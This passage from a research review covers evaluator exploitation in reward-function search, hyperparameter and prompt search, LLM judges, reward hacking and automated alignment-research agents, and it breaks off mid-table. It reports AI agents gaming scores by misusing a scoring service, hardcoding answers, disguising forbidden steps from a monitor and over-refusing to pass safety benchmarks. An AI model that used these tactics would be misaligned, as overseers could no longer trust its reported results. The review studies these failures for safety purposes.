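The claims in these papers are hard to combine because each paper compares its own method with others under its own conditions. The BIRD researchers implemented 14 published methods in one program and compared six of them on 21 tasks: Eureka, REvolve, RDA, CARD, RF-Agent and R\*, a variant of Eureka that also tunes the numbers in each reward function. The same language model wrote all the reward functions, and every method used the same learning algorithm on a given benchmark. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

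REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth. In this comparison, REvolve used a benchmark's own measure instead of human raters. No other method consistently beat the rest. RF-Agent's tree search, for example, had no clear overall advantage over Eureka's simpler approach.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

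- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward under its own reward function, rather than at the end;
- summarising the feedback to the language model;
- using task success as the score;
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation.

More rounds also brought diminishing returns. The researchers suggest that later rounds mostly adjust the weights in a sum and rarely change its structure. When they split a fixed budget of 16 candidates differently between rounds, results hardly changed on seven of ten tasks. Forty small variations on one reward function explore far less than forty different ideas would, so selection pressure, whether towards good behaviour or exploits, may be weaker than the number of candidates suggests.

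Another analysis measured the distance between the winning reward functions and the benchmark's own reward (the reference reward). The distance is 0 when two reward functions favour the same behaviour and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance rose by at most 0.06 over five rounds. Across tasks, it had almost no correlation with the benchmark score. A growing distance from the reference reward is therefore poor evidence that a search has started to exploit its evaluator.

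The researchers also ran a small search over the search method. They tried 24 versions of RDA on four tasks and stopped when one, ERA-U, beat the original by 0.21 in success rate. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-U and a variant that ranks candidates by the benchmark's measure took the top two places. Both kept those places after the researchers removed every task used in development, so the gains were not specific to those tasks. Within each search, ERA-U used only a vision-language judge to rank candidates, yet it clearly outperformed RDA on benchmark scores that were not available to the judge.

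### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done. They did not know which method had produced each clip.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human completion rating | Rank correlation |
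|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care of patients) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters gave more credit than the benchmark did. They saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot, so they probably missed failures that the benchmark detected. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark gave more credit because it rewarded upright forward movement that the raters did not regard as walking.

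Nine of the 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A high score therefore did not guarantee a recognisable walk or crawl. This does not show that high scores make behaviour worse, because nearly every policy on those tasks looked unnatural. Of 73 naturalness ratings, 70 were the lowest possible.

#### Why the scripted policies matter

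A bad gait in a learned policy may come from a poor reward function written by the language model, a strange solution found by reinforcement learning, or a flaw in the benchmark. To test the benchmark separately, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned reference rewards comparable to those of the high-scoring learned policies.

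These scripted movements involved no training and no reward written by a language model, so their high scores can only be due to the evaluator. In the notation used here, the scripts are examples of $F > G$. They prove that the blind spot exists, but not how often a search will find it. A walking test that also measured distance travelled should catch the rocking but would miss the backward hopping.

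#### Force on a patient's arm

The most worrying policy came from an Assistax task in which a robot scratches a patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but their weights were too low to rule this out. A separate Assistax reward, meant to reflect patients' preferences, served as a held-out evaluator and gave the policy a poor score.

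#### The judge on high-scoring policies

The researchers also compared a vision-language judge with the benchmark scores. Human completion ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a policy scored low or high. The judge's ratings were about as close for low and intermediate scores, but for high-scoring policies the difference grew to about 0.42. The benchmark overrates some policies, so the judge may be right in some of these disagreements. But if the judge ranks good policies inaccurately, a search that relies on it will get worse at choosing between candidates as they improve. The judge had also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, a problem discovered only when people inspected the clips.

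This human check is small, and both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings of completion correlated at 0.83, but their ratings of naturalness correlated at only 0.54. They chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the share of bad behaviour in the sample is not an estimate of how common it is among search winners.

### Whether stronger search would widen the gap

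The BIRD researchers hypothesize that as these methods improve, the gap between score and naturalness will widen unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They did not measure whether the gap was larger after five rounds than after one, or with forty candidates than with eight.

Better search has brought large gains on tasks where success is easy to measure. Chang and colleagues compared methods on six simulated tasks, including opening a cabinet. The averages below are scaled so that a sparse reward for success scores 0 and the benchmark's human-written reward scores 1.

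| | Cabinet task, raw score | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 0.82 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 1.00 | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Chang and colleagues retrained R2E's final reward functions with five random seeds, so luck in the search cannot explain its result. Much of the average improvement comes from the cabinet task, where the human-written reward worked badly, but gains remain without that task. Because a cabinet is either open or not, the score is unlikely to misrepresent the outcome, though it doesn't measure how roughly the robot handled the door.

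Lee and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing the prediction, because they measured both whether policies succeeded and how well they followed the instruction. On the package task, RDA's success rate reached 1.0 early in the search, when its instruction-following score was only 0.30. Further rounds raised that score to 0.68, while Eureka's reached 0.28. More search narrowed the gap between success and instruction-following because the evaluator's input showed how the robot moved the package. This fits the condition in the BIRD researchers' prediction.

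Lee and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per round on two tasks. Increasing it from one to eight raised the success rate from 0.20 to 1.00 and the score for following the instruction from 0.46 to 0.84. GPT-4.1 assigned the second score, whereas GPT-5 had guided the search, so the improvement was not limited to the model used in the search. But both models judged from images of the robot, and neither could have measured a force like the one on the patient's arm. A stricter test would use people and force sensors to evaluate the winning candidates from the first and last rounds of the same searches.

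## Overfitting in hyperparameter search and prompt search

Few researchers can repeat a search that takes hundreds of GPU hours enough times to measure how often it ends badly. Hyperparameter search and prompt search take much less computing, so there is more evidence about them. Hyperparameter search tunes the settings of a training algorithm, such as its learning rate. Prompt search rewrites the instructions that a language model receives with each task. Like objective search, both change something that influences a system's behaviour, score the resulting system and keep the best-scoring version.

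Unlike a search over reward functions, neither hyperparameter search nor prompt search needs to change what the system is trained to pursue. An image classifier with a new learning rate still learns to match the same labels, and a language model with a new prompt keeps the same weights, but a new reward function changes the target of training. A bad learning rate therefore usually produces a system that does the intended task less well, while a bad reward function can produce one that does something else competently. Prompts fall in between, since instructions can specify a goal. Both searches are better evidence about selection by an imperfect score than about the effects of training on a bad objective.

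### Overtuning

To tune hyperparameters, a researcher trains a model with each setting, scores it on validation data that the model did not train on, and keeps the best setting so far. The score comes from a limited sample, so a lucky setting can displace a better one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call the resulting loss overtuning. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the setting with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be the error on new data of a model trained with setting $\lambda$. Then

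$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda^*_s)$$

The formula compares the current leader only with earlier leaders, so it measures how much performance was lost by replacing a better leader with a worse one. To compare tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide this loss by the largest improvement any leader so far has made over the first or default setting.

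Suppose the default setting has a true error of 20%, and the search finds one with 15%. If the search then replaces that setting with one that has a better validation score but a true error of 16%, overtuning is 1 percentage point and relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2. If the replacement has a true error of 21%, relative overtuning is 6/5, or 1.2. Any value above 1 means that the final setting is worse than the default.

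Overtuning occurs only when $G$, the performance on new data, falls below a level that the search had already reached. It differs from the gap between a setting's validation score and its performance on new data, which corresponds to $F - G$ and can widen while the search keeps finding better settings.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs covering many datasets, learning algorithms and performance measures. These runs used settings chosen at random or from a fixed grid.

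| Relative overtuning | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | about 60% |
| Below 0.1 | about 10% |
| 0.1 to 1 | about 20% |
| Above 1 (worse than the first or default setting) | about 10% |

These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable or undefined for them. Some of those runs may also have ended below their starting point, so the share of all tuning runs that do harm could be higher or lower than 10%. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15%.

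In a closer analysis of 14,400 random searches, each with 500 settings, the odds of overtuning rose with the number of settings tried and then levelled off. In the fitted model, they peak after about 380 settings, at a little over twice their initial value. Using ten times as much data cut the odds by almost half, and averaging the score over many splits of the data cut them by more than a third compared with a single split.

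Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with Bayesian optimization, an adaptive method. Over 250 settings, two versions of it had 9% and 21% higher odds of overtuning than random search. But the overtuning that did occur was about a quarter smaller, and one version found settings that did significantly better on new data. This may be because Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the scores, which smooths out some of the luck in each one. They also discuss a comparison on 64 datasets, in which Bayesian optimization inflated the validation score more than random search did but gave slightly better results on new data. This resembles the worked case with normal errors, in which a stronger search leads designers to overestimate their system more but still gives them a better one.

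### Years of tuning on the same test sets

Searches on public benchmarks last much longer, because whole research communities try out ideas on the same test data for years. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains that an analyst who adapts to earlier scores can, in principle, substantially overfit a test set with relatively few queries. In practice, something seems to prevent such severe overfitting.

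For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled photographs, repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were less accurate on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

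Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder to classify, and the pattern across models suggests that overfitting was not the cause. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old photographs, recent models should have kept less of their advantage on the new ones. Instead, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

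Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors could check their progress on a public ranking as often as the rules allowed, but a separate test, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting when they compared the two rankings.

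A recent experiment measured the effect directly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then picked the best by validation score and, separately, the best by score on the final test itself. The difference in test accuracy between the two picks is the inflation caused by tuning on the test. These are the results for three of the benchmarks, with eight types of model on each:

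| | MNIST-1D (simple signals) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | MRPC (paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation, in points of accuracy | 0.7 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Standard deviation between runs, in points | 1.8 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Runs with no inflation | 41% | 48% | 13% |

Most of the runs without inflation avoided it because the same setting won on both sets of data. Tuning every model on the test data did not change the ranking of model types on three benchmarks, and it swapped one neighbouring pair on each of the other two.

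The experiment covers only a single random search at small budgets, whereas real projects can involve years of searches, as well as tuning that nobody counts. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people who try different ways of preparing their data are also tuning, often without realising it, and so may not report or correct for it. Reward designers who work by trial and error can easily make the same mistake.

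Simple arithmetic helps explain why a large test set resists this kind of selection. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its score on $N$ independent examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 95% on 10,000 examples is 0.22 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.7 points too high on average if the errors in their scores were independent. Real models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so 1,000 of them are equivalent to far fewer independent draws.

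### Why a noisy score differs from one with a blind spot

The evaluator's error for candidate $i$ has two parts:

$$F_i - G_i = b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The noise, $\varepsilon_i$, changes with each sample of test data and averages to zero. Quadrupling the test data halves its typical size. The bias, $b_i$, which is positive for a blind spot, is the same in every sample, so more data does not reduce it.

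Testing on fresh data from the same source can therefore reveal overfitting to noise, but not a bias that both datasets share. A classifier that recognises boats by the water around them would do well on the old photographs and the new ones that Recht and colleagues collected, as long as both sets showed boats on water.

The overtuning results are almost entirely about noise. The validation and test scores apply the same measure to different samples, so comparing them reveals little about flaws in the measure itself. The 10% figure is evidence of how often luck alone spoils a search. Neither that figure nor the reassuring results on public benchmarks show how often a search exploits a flaw in what the evaluator measures.

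### Rewriting a prompt from its failures

A prompt optimizer starts with a working prompt and a small set of example tasks. A language model attempts the tasks, and an evaluator scores the answers. Another language model reads the failures, diagnoses their cause and proposes an edit. If the edited prompt scores at least as well, the optimizer keeps it and begins another round. The procedure closely resembles Eureka's, but evaluating each candidate requires a batch of answers instead of a training run.

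The example sets are often tiny. With 24 examples and a true accuracy of 67%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is almost 10 points. The best of ten equally good prompts would score about 15 points above its true accuracy on average if their errors were independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, yet their accuracy differed by more than 8 points on 120 new examples.

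Gains from prompt search usually shrink on new tasks but don't disappear. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones. Of the 12 runs that improved on the tuning examples, nine also improved on the new examples, and the other three each did worse by one example. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks, but the winning prompt raised the average score on 500 tasks about unfamiliar topics from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the validation tasks was larger, which the paper attributes to selecting the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

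Some prompt searches make performance much worse. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts optimized on 30 examples by a method called GEPA scored 34.0% on the test, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. The test had only 50 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a 28-point difference.

*TextReg* (2026) describes how a prompt can overfit as the optimizer responds to individual failures. The prompt often grows longer and accumulates narrow instructions that suit particular examples. It may then work on new examples of the same kind but fail on harder or slightly different tasks, much like the reward functions that worked for one learner or layout and failed for another.

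### When a model judges the answers

The evaluator in a prompt search is often another language model. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running prompt optimizers in production, mostly on legal and commercial documents. In one kind of task, an agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke the rules, quote the relevant passage, and explain the problem. A model judge compared the explanation with one written by a human reviewer.

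The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily, and the optimizer edited the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with fixed wording full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

So $F$ rose by 57 points with no improvement in the underlying task, and the rise was not evidence of a better agent. But the case does not show that $G$ fell, and the original score may have been too low. Wahi also found that such judges sometimes failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some of the new passes may have been deserved.

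Testing on new clauses would not have revealed the problem, because the agent would have used the same wording and the same judge would have approved it. This weakens some of the evidence that prompt search generalizes. On Wahi's largest set of tasks, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones. The similar gains suggest that optimization had not simply fitted the prompt to the training cases, but they do not rule out a blind spot in the evaluation, because both groups were judged the same way. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* also scored its 500 new tasks with the reward that had guided the search.

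In another of Wahi's cases, the agent did get worse. A software error had reversed some of the human labels, so the evaluator marked the agent wrong when it correctly reported missing tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent lose a correct behaviour. Rerunning the evaluation would have given the same wrong answer, so the error was a bias, not noise. Wahi makes the same distinction about model judges' tendency to be too generous, calling it "not noise but a consistent direction of error".

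These are individual examples that Wahi came across while pursuing other goals, so they don't measure how common such failures are. Most of the task sets had fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, and all the models were from one family.

### Searching for a better judge

Developers can also optimize the judge's own instructions, which makes the evaluator the product of a search. Wahi tuned a prompt for judging code quality on 15 software directories that senior engineers had scored. The judge's scores matched the engineers' exactly in 80% of cases. With the same prompt, the judge matched the reference scores for only 51.9% of the 54 repositories in the full benchmark.

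That is 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, as Wahi's description suggests, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But the reference scores for those 39 came from a language model that Wahi had tuned to imitate the engineers. Part of the drop may have occurred because the judge's scores differed more from that model's than they would have from people's.

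Four rounds of rewriting the judge's scoring rules did not improve agreement. Agreement rose only when Wahi required the judge to give its reasons before its score, which increased matches from 23 repositories in the previous round to 28. With the original rules, 25 had matched, so the net gain was three.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, optimized a judge's instructions against known outcomes, such as whether an agent had made the right change to a customer database. On new customer-service tasks, this judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a generic judge. This is a useful improvement because false passes are the errors that create blind spots. However, the whole difference between the judges on these tasks came from three attempts, and their overall agreement with the true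 outcomes did not differ significantly.

### Which of a judge's errors optimization finds

An evaluator can have many flaws that no search exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether one can predict which flaw a search will exploit first. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with a model judge as the only source of reward. The judges wrongly accepted several kinds of answer that contained no mathematics.

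For a flaw to spread, the model must sometimes produce the faulty answer and the judge must sometimes accept it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates and call the product the flaw's exposure. If the model gives $N$ answers in each training step, produces a kind of faulty answer with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $a$, the expected number of rewarded faulty answers per step is

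$$N \times p \times a$$

The experiments used 256 answers per step. A flaw that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge misses 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge misses only 40% of the time is rewarded about 4.1 times per step, so the model should exploit the second flaw first, even though the judge catches it more often.

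Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the first flaw to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6, and was the one the model produced most often in only 2. Six more runs used pairs of flaws chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions, and exposure predicted correctly in all six. But it did not predict what happened later, since a flaw that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first one.

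Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On easy ones, most honest answers also earn the reward, so a faulty answer has little advantage. Likewise, a search over reward functions selects an exploitative policy only if it outscores the honest ones, so a blind spot in the evaluator is more dangerous on tasks that few candidate reward functions can train a policy to do.

The evidence comes from one small model and known types of flaw. On its own, the model almost never produced answers that exploited these flaws (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added such answers to its earlier training data at chosen rates. The three runs without these additions led to no exploitation within 300 steps.

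In the worked case with the −5 policy, the risk was about $n \times p$, the number of candidates times the share with the flaw. Multiplying by $a$ extends this to evaluators that only sometimes reward the flaw. Selection requires fewer successes than gradual training. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a flaw was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it began to take over, whereas a search that keeps only its top scorer can select an exploit the first time it appears. However, an objective search gets perhaps 80 chances to find an exploit, while a 300-step training run gets 76,800.

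The rate $p$ also changes if the search learns from the evaluator. Wahi's optimizer identified the terms the judge rewarded and wrote them into the prompt, instead of relying on chance to produce an explanation that used them. That single edit raised $p$. Exposure measured before an adaptive search can therefore underestimate the risk considerably.

### Sampling, prompt evolution and reinforcement learning compared

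Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared how well different methods find loopholes given the same number of attempts. They built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance and healthcare. For each system, a language model that hasn't been told to look for loopholes proposes plans meant to score well under the written rules, and a simulator run by another model scores them.

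The historical set has 32 systems based on real regulations, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. The synthetic set has 20 invented systems with planted loopholes, and the fictional set moves those 20 into imaginary worlds.

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses all its attempts at once. Repeated prompting adds a growing list of closed loopholes to the instructions, so the model has to find new ones. Prompt evolution uses a language model to combine and alter earlier candidates. Reinforcement learning also shows the model the list of closed loopholes, but updates its weights after each round. These are the average percentages of known loopholes that each method found:

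| | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Prompt evolution | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that updating the weights works better than searching with a fixed model, but only the results on the historical set support this. Prompt evolution did best on the synthetic set by a small margin, and plain sampling did best on the fictional set. Repeated prompting used information from earlier rounds but still did worse than plain sampling on two of the three sets, so an adaptive method does not always find more.

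The measure also favours breadth, since it counts how many different known loopholes a method finds. An objective search selects only one objective, so the highest score it can reach matters more than the variety of loopholes. Reinforcement learning may have a larger advantage in highest score. In one social media simulation, its best plan scored about 25 times as high as the best from repeated prompting, although this is a single example.

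Reinforcement learning also changed how the model approached new rules. After training only on the historical set, the model found a share of the loopholes in each invented set that was over 15 percentage points higher than models trained directly on those sets found. That figure comes from the best of several checkpoints, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Best-of-$n$ sampling has no such lasting effect because it doesn't change the model's weights.

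## AI agents that search for training methods

Eureka's language model writes reward functions, but people choose everything else about training, including the learning algorithm and the data. Newer systems leave most of these choices to AI agents, which are language models that write code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. These agents can change the loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to minimize. A loss function does the same job as a reward function with the sign reversed, so a search for a training method can include a search for an objective.

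Systems differ in how much of the objective agents can change. In *LLMZero* (2026), agents adjust the reinforcement learning strategy but keep the objective fixed. In *AutoSFT* (2026), agents search over the examples that a model learns to imitate, while the training script stays fixed. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents may collect data and use any method that raises a model's score on a target benchmark.

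The formula for reward design fixed the training procedure $A$ and varied only the reward function $R$. Agents that search over whole methods vary both, so a success or failure is weak evidence about the objective unless the experiment restricts the other parts of the method.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study of such agents by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weaker model had 0.5 billion parameters and the stronger one had 4 billion.

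The evaluator was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

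Some of the agents' methods included new objectives. One, which reached 0.93, first trained the student on a selection of the teacher's labels and then adjusted it to raise the average of

$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big) \times |2p - 1|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the student gives to the first reply, and $p'$ is the probability it gives to the first reply after the two swap places. A student that gives 0.9 to the same reply in both orders scores 0.8, while one that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first scores 0.16.

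This objective contains no information about which reply is better. A student that always chose the longer reply with complete confidence would get a perfect score. The method depends on the earlier training to make the student's choices roughly correct, and on using PGR to reject versions whose choices become less accurate.

### High scores without the intended learning

PGR measures accuracy, but the researchers wanted methods that learn from a weak teacher. The agents found several ways to raise PGR without learning from the teacher. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher. When judging whether code was correct, some agents grouped solutions by the model that had written them, because some models were right more often. Others ran the code. Some agents also misused the scoring service to get information about the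 answers.

Agents also trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries and used chat preferences for the main search because that dataset was harder to exploit.

Akhbari calls the harm from ranking many attempts with a flawed score an "overfitting tax" and uses this study as an example. This tax depends on the total number of attempts, so spreading them over more generations need not reduce it. But the label covers two different problems. Keeping a lucky seed is a case of the optimizer's curse, while the most-common-answer trick exploits a blind spot in the score and kept working on a second set of mathematics problems from a different source. Limiting submissions did not solve either problem in practice, because the tricks disappeared only when the limit was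 around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Agents can also search for a long time without much overfitting to noise. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran agents on eight datasets, including one for training a reward model. When the agents received only a validation score for each model, their gains carried over to hidden data. The agents did as well or better when told only whether their latest model beat the previous best.

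That restriction allows a guarantee. In 50 attempts with seven improvements, the improvements can fall in about 14 million different patterns. The agent's choices can depend on the validation data only through this pattern, so luck has limited room. With $N$ possible patterns, $n$ validation examples and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the error in the measured accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

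With 5,000 examples and an overall failure probability of 5%, split evenly among the seven improvements, this comes to 4.7 percentage points.

The agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Behavior also varied between agents in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), where one agent that could see the scoring data wrote the answers into its program in all three of its runs and another never did.

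In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the validation data and the hidden data came from the same source, so the guarantee would not have revealed the most-common-answer trick.

### Transfer to new tasks

Wen and colleagues also applied two legitimate methods from chat to mathematics and code, changing the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own predictions from before training, which were much weaker on code.

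A third trial used a method that had reached 0.78 on the chat data. The researchers adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, where it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They tried only one way of reading the model's preferences and suspect it was too crude. Failures like this seem closer to overfitting to a setup than to exploiting an evaluator, because the method really was accurate on hidden chat data.

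### A search across ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of reducing ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. These included agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and following instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection).

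For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. A monitoring model rejected code that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

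Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. For benchmark $b$, the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed is

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

and the overall score is the geometric mean of these shares,

$$F = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 19%. If one benchmark shows no improvement, the score is zero. An agent therefore gains little from a trick that works on only one benchmark.

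The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then tested each of these methods on a hidden benchmark not used in the search.

| Failure | Gap closed | How the hidden benchmark differed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | A model using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new kind of attack and another way of grading |
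| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from one of the scored benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games, from one of the scored benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with them behaved more safely in almost every comparison under Petri, an open-source audit. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, then a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10.

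The agents outscored ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues also point out that each agent result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upward.

The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so the standard error of a 50% score is 3.5 points. If errors were independent, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 9 points too high on one benchmark. Luck may therefore explain part of the smaller gains, but it could hardly explain a winning method that closes 82% of the gap.

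A separate monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 of them, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the flagged methods became a reported winner. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

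### One benchmark against several

Chen and colleagues tested whether the range of benchmarks mattered by running a prompt-injection team with only one scored benchmark. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two other benchmarks in the usual set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. But when they tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had not been optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

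In these searches, $F$ rose a lot while scores on related, unseen tests mostly stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that a narrow evaluator overstates improvement, but weaker evidence that the search harms performance on the unseen tests.

Combining several benchmarks, like combining the tests in MacDermott's filter, doesn't correct a flaw they all share. A model that refuses every request will do well on any benchmark that counts harmful answers. Among the jailbreak teams' methods, those that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, while accepted methods closed 29%.

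Two larger searches show what such a flaw can do. For a week, twelve agents trained a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve trained one with 72 billion. A Petri audit covering ten failures provided the score, and a separate rating from 1 to 10 measured unnecessary refusals. For the 32-billion-parameter model:

| | Safety score | Refusal rating |
|---|---|---|
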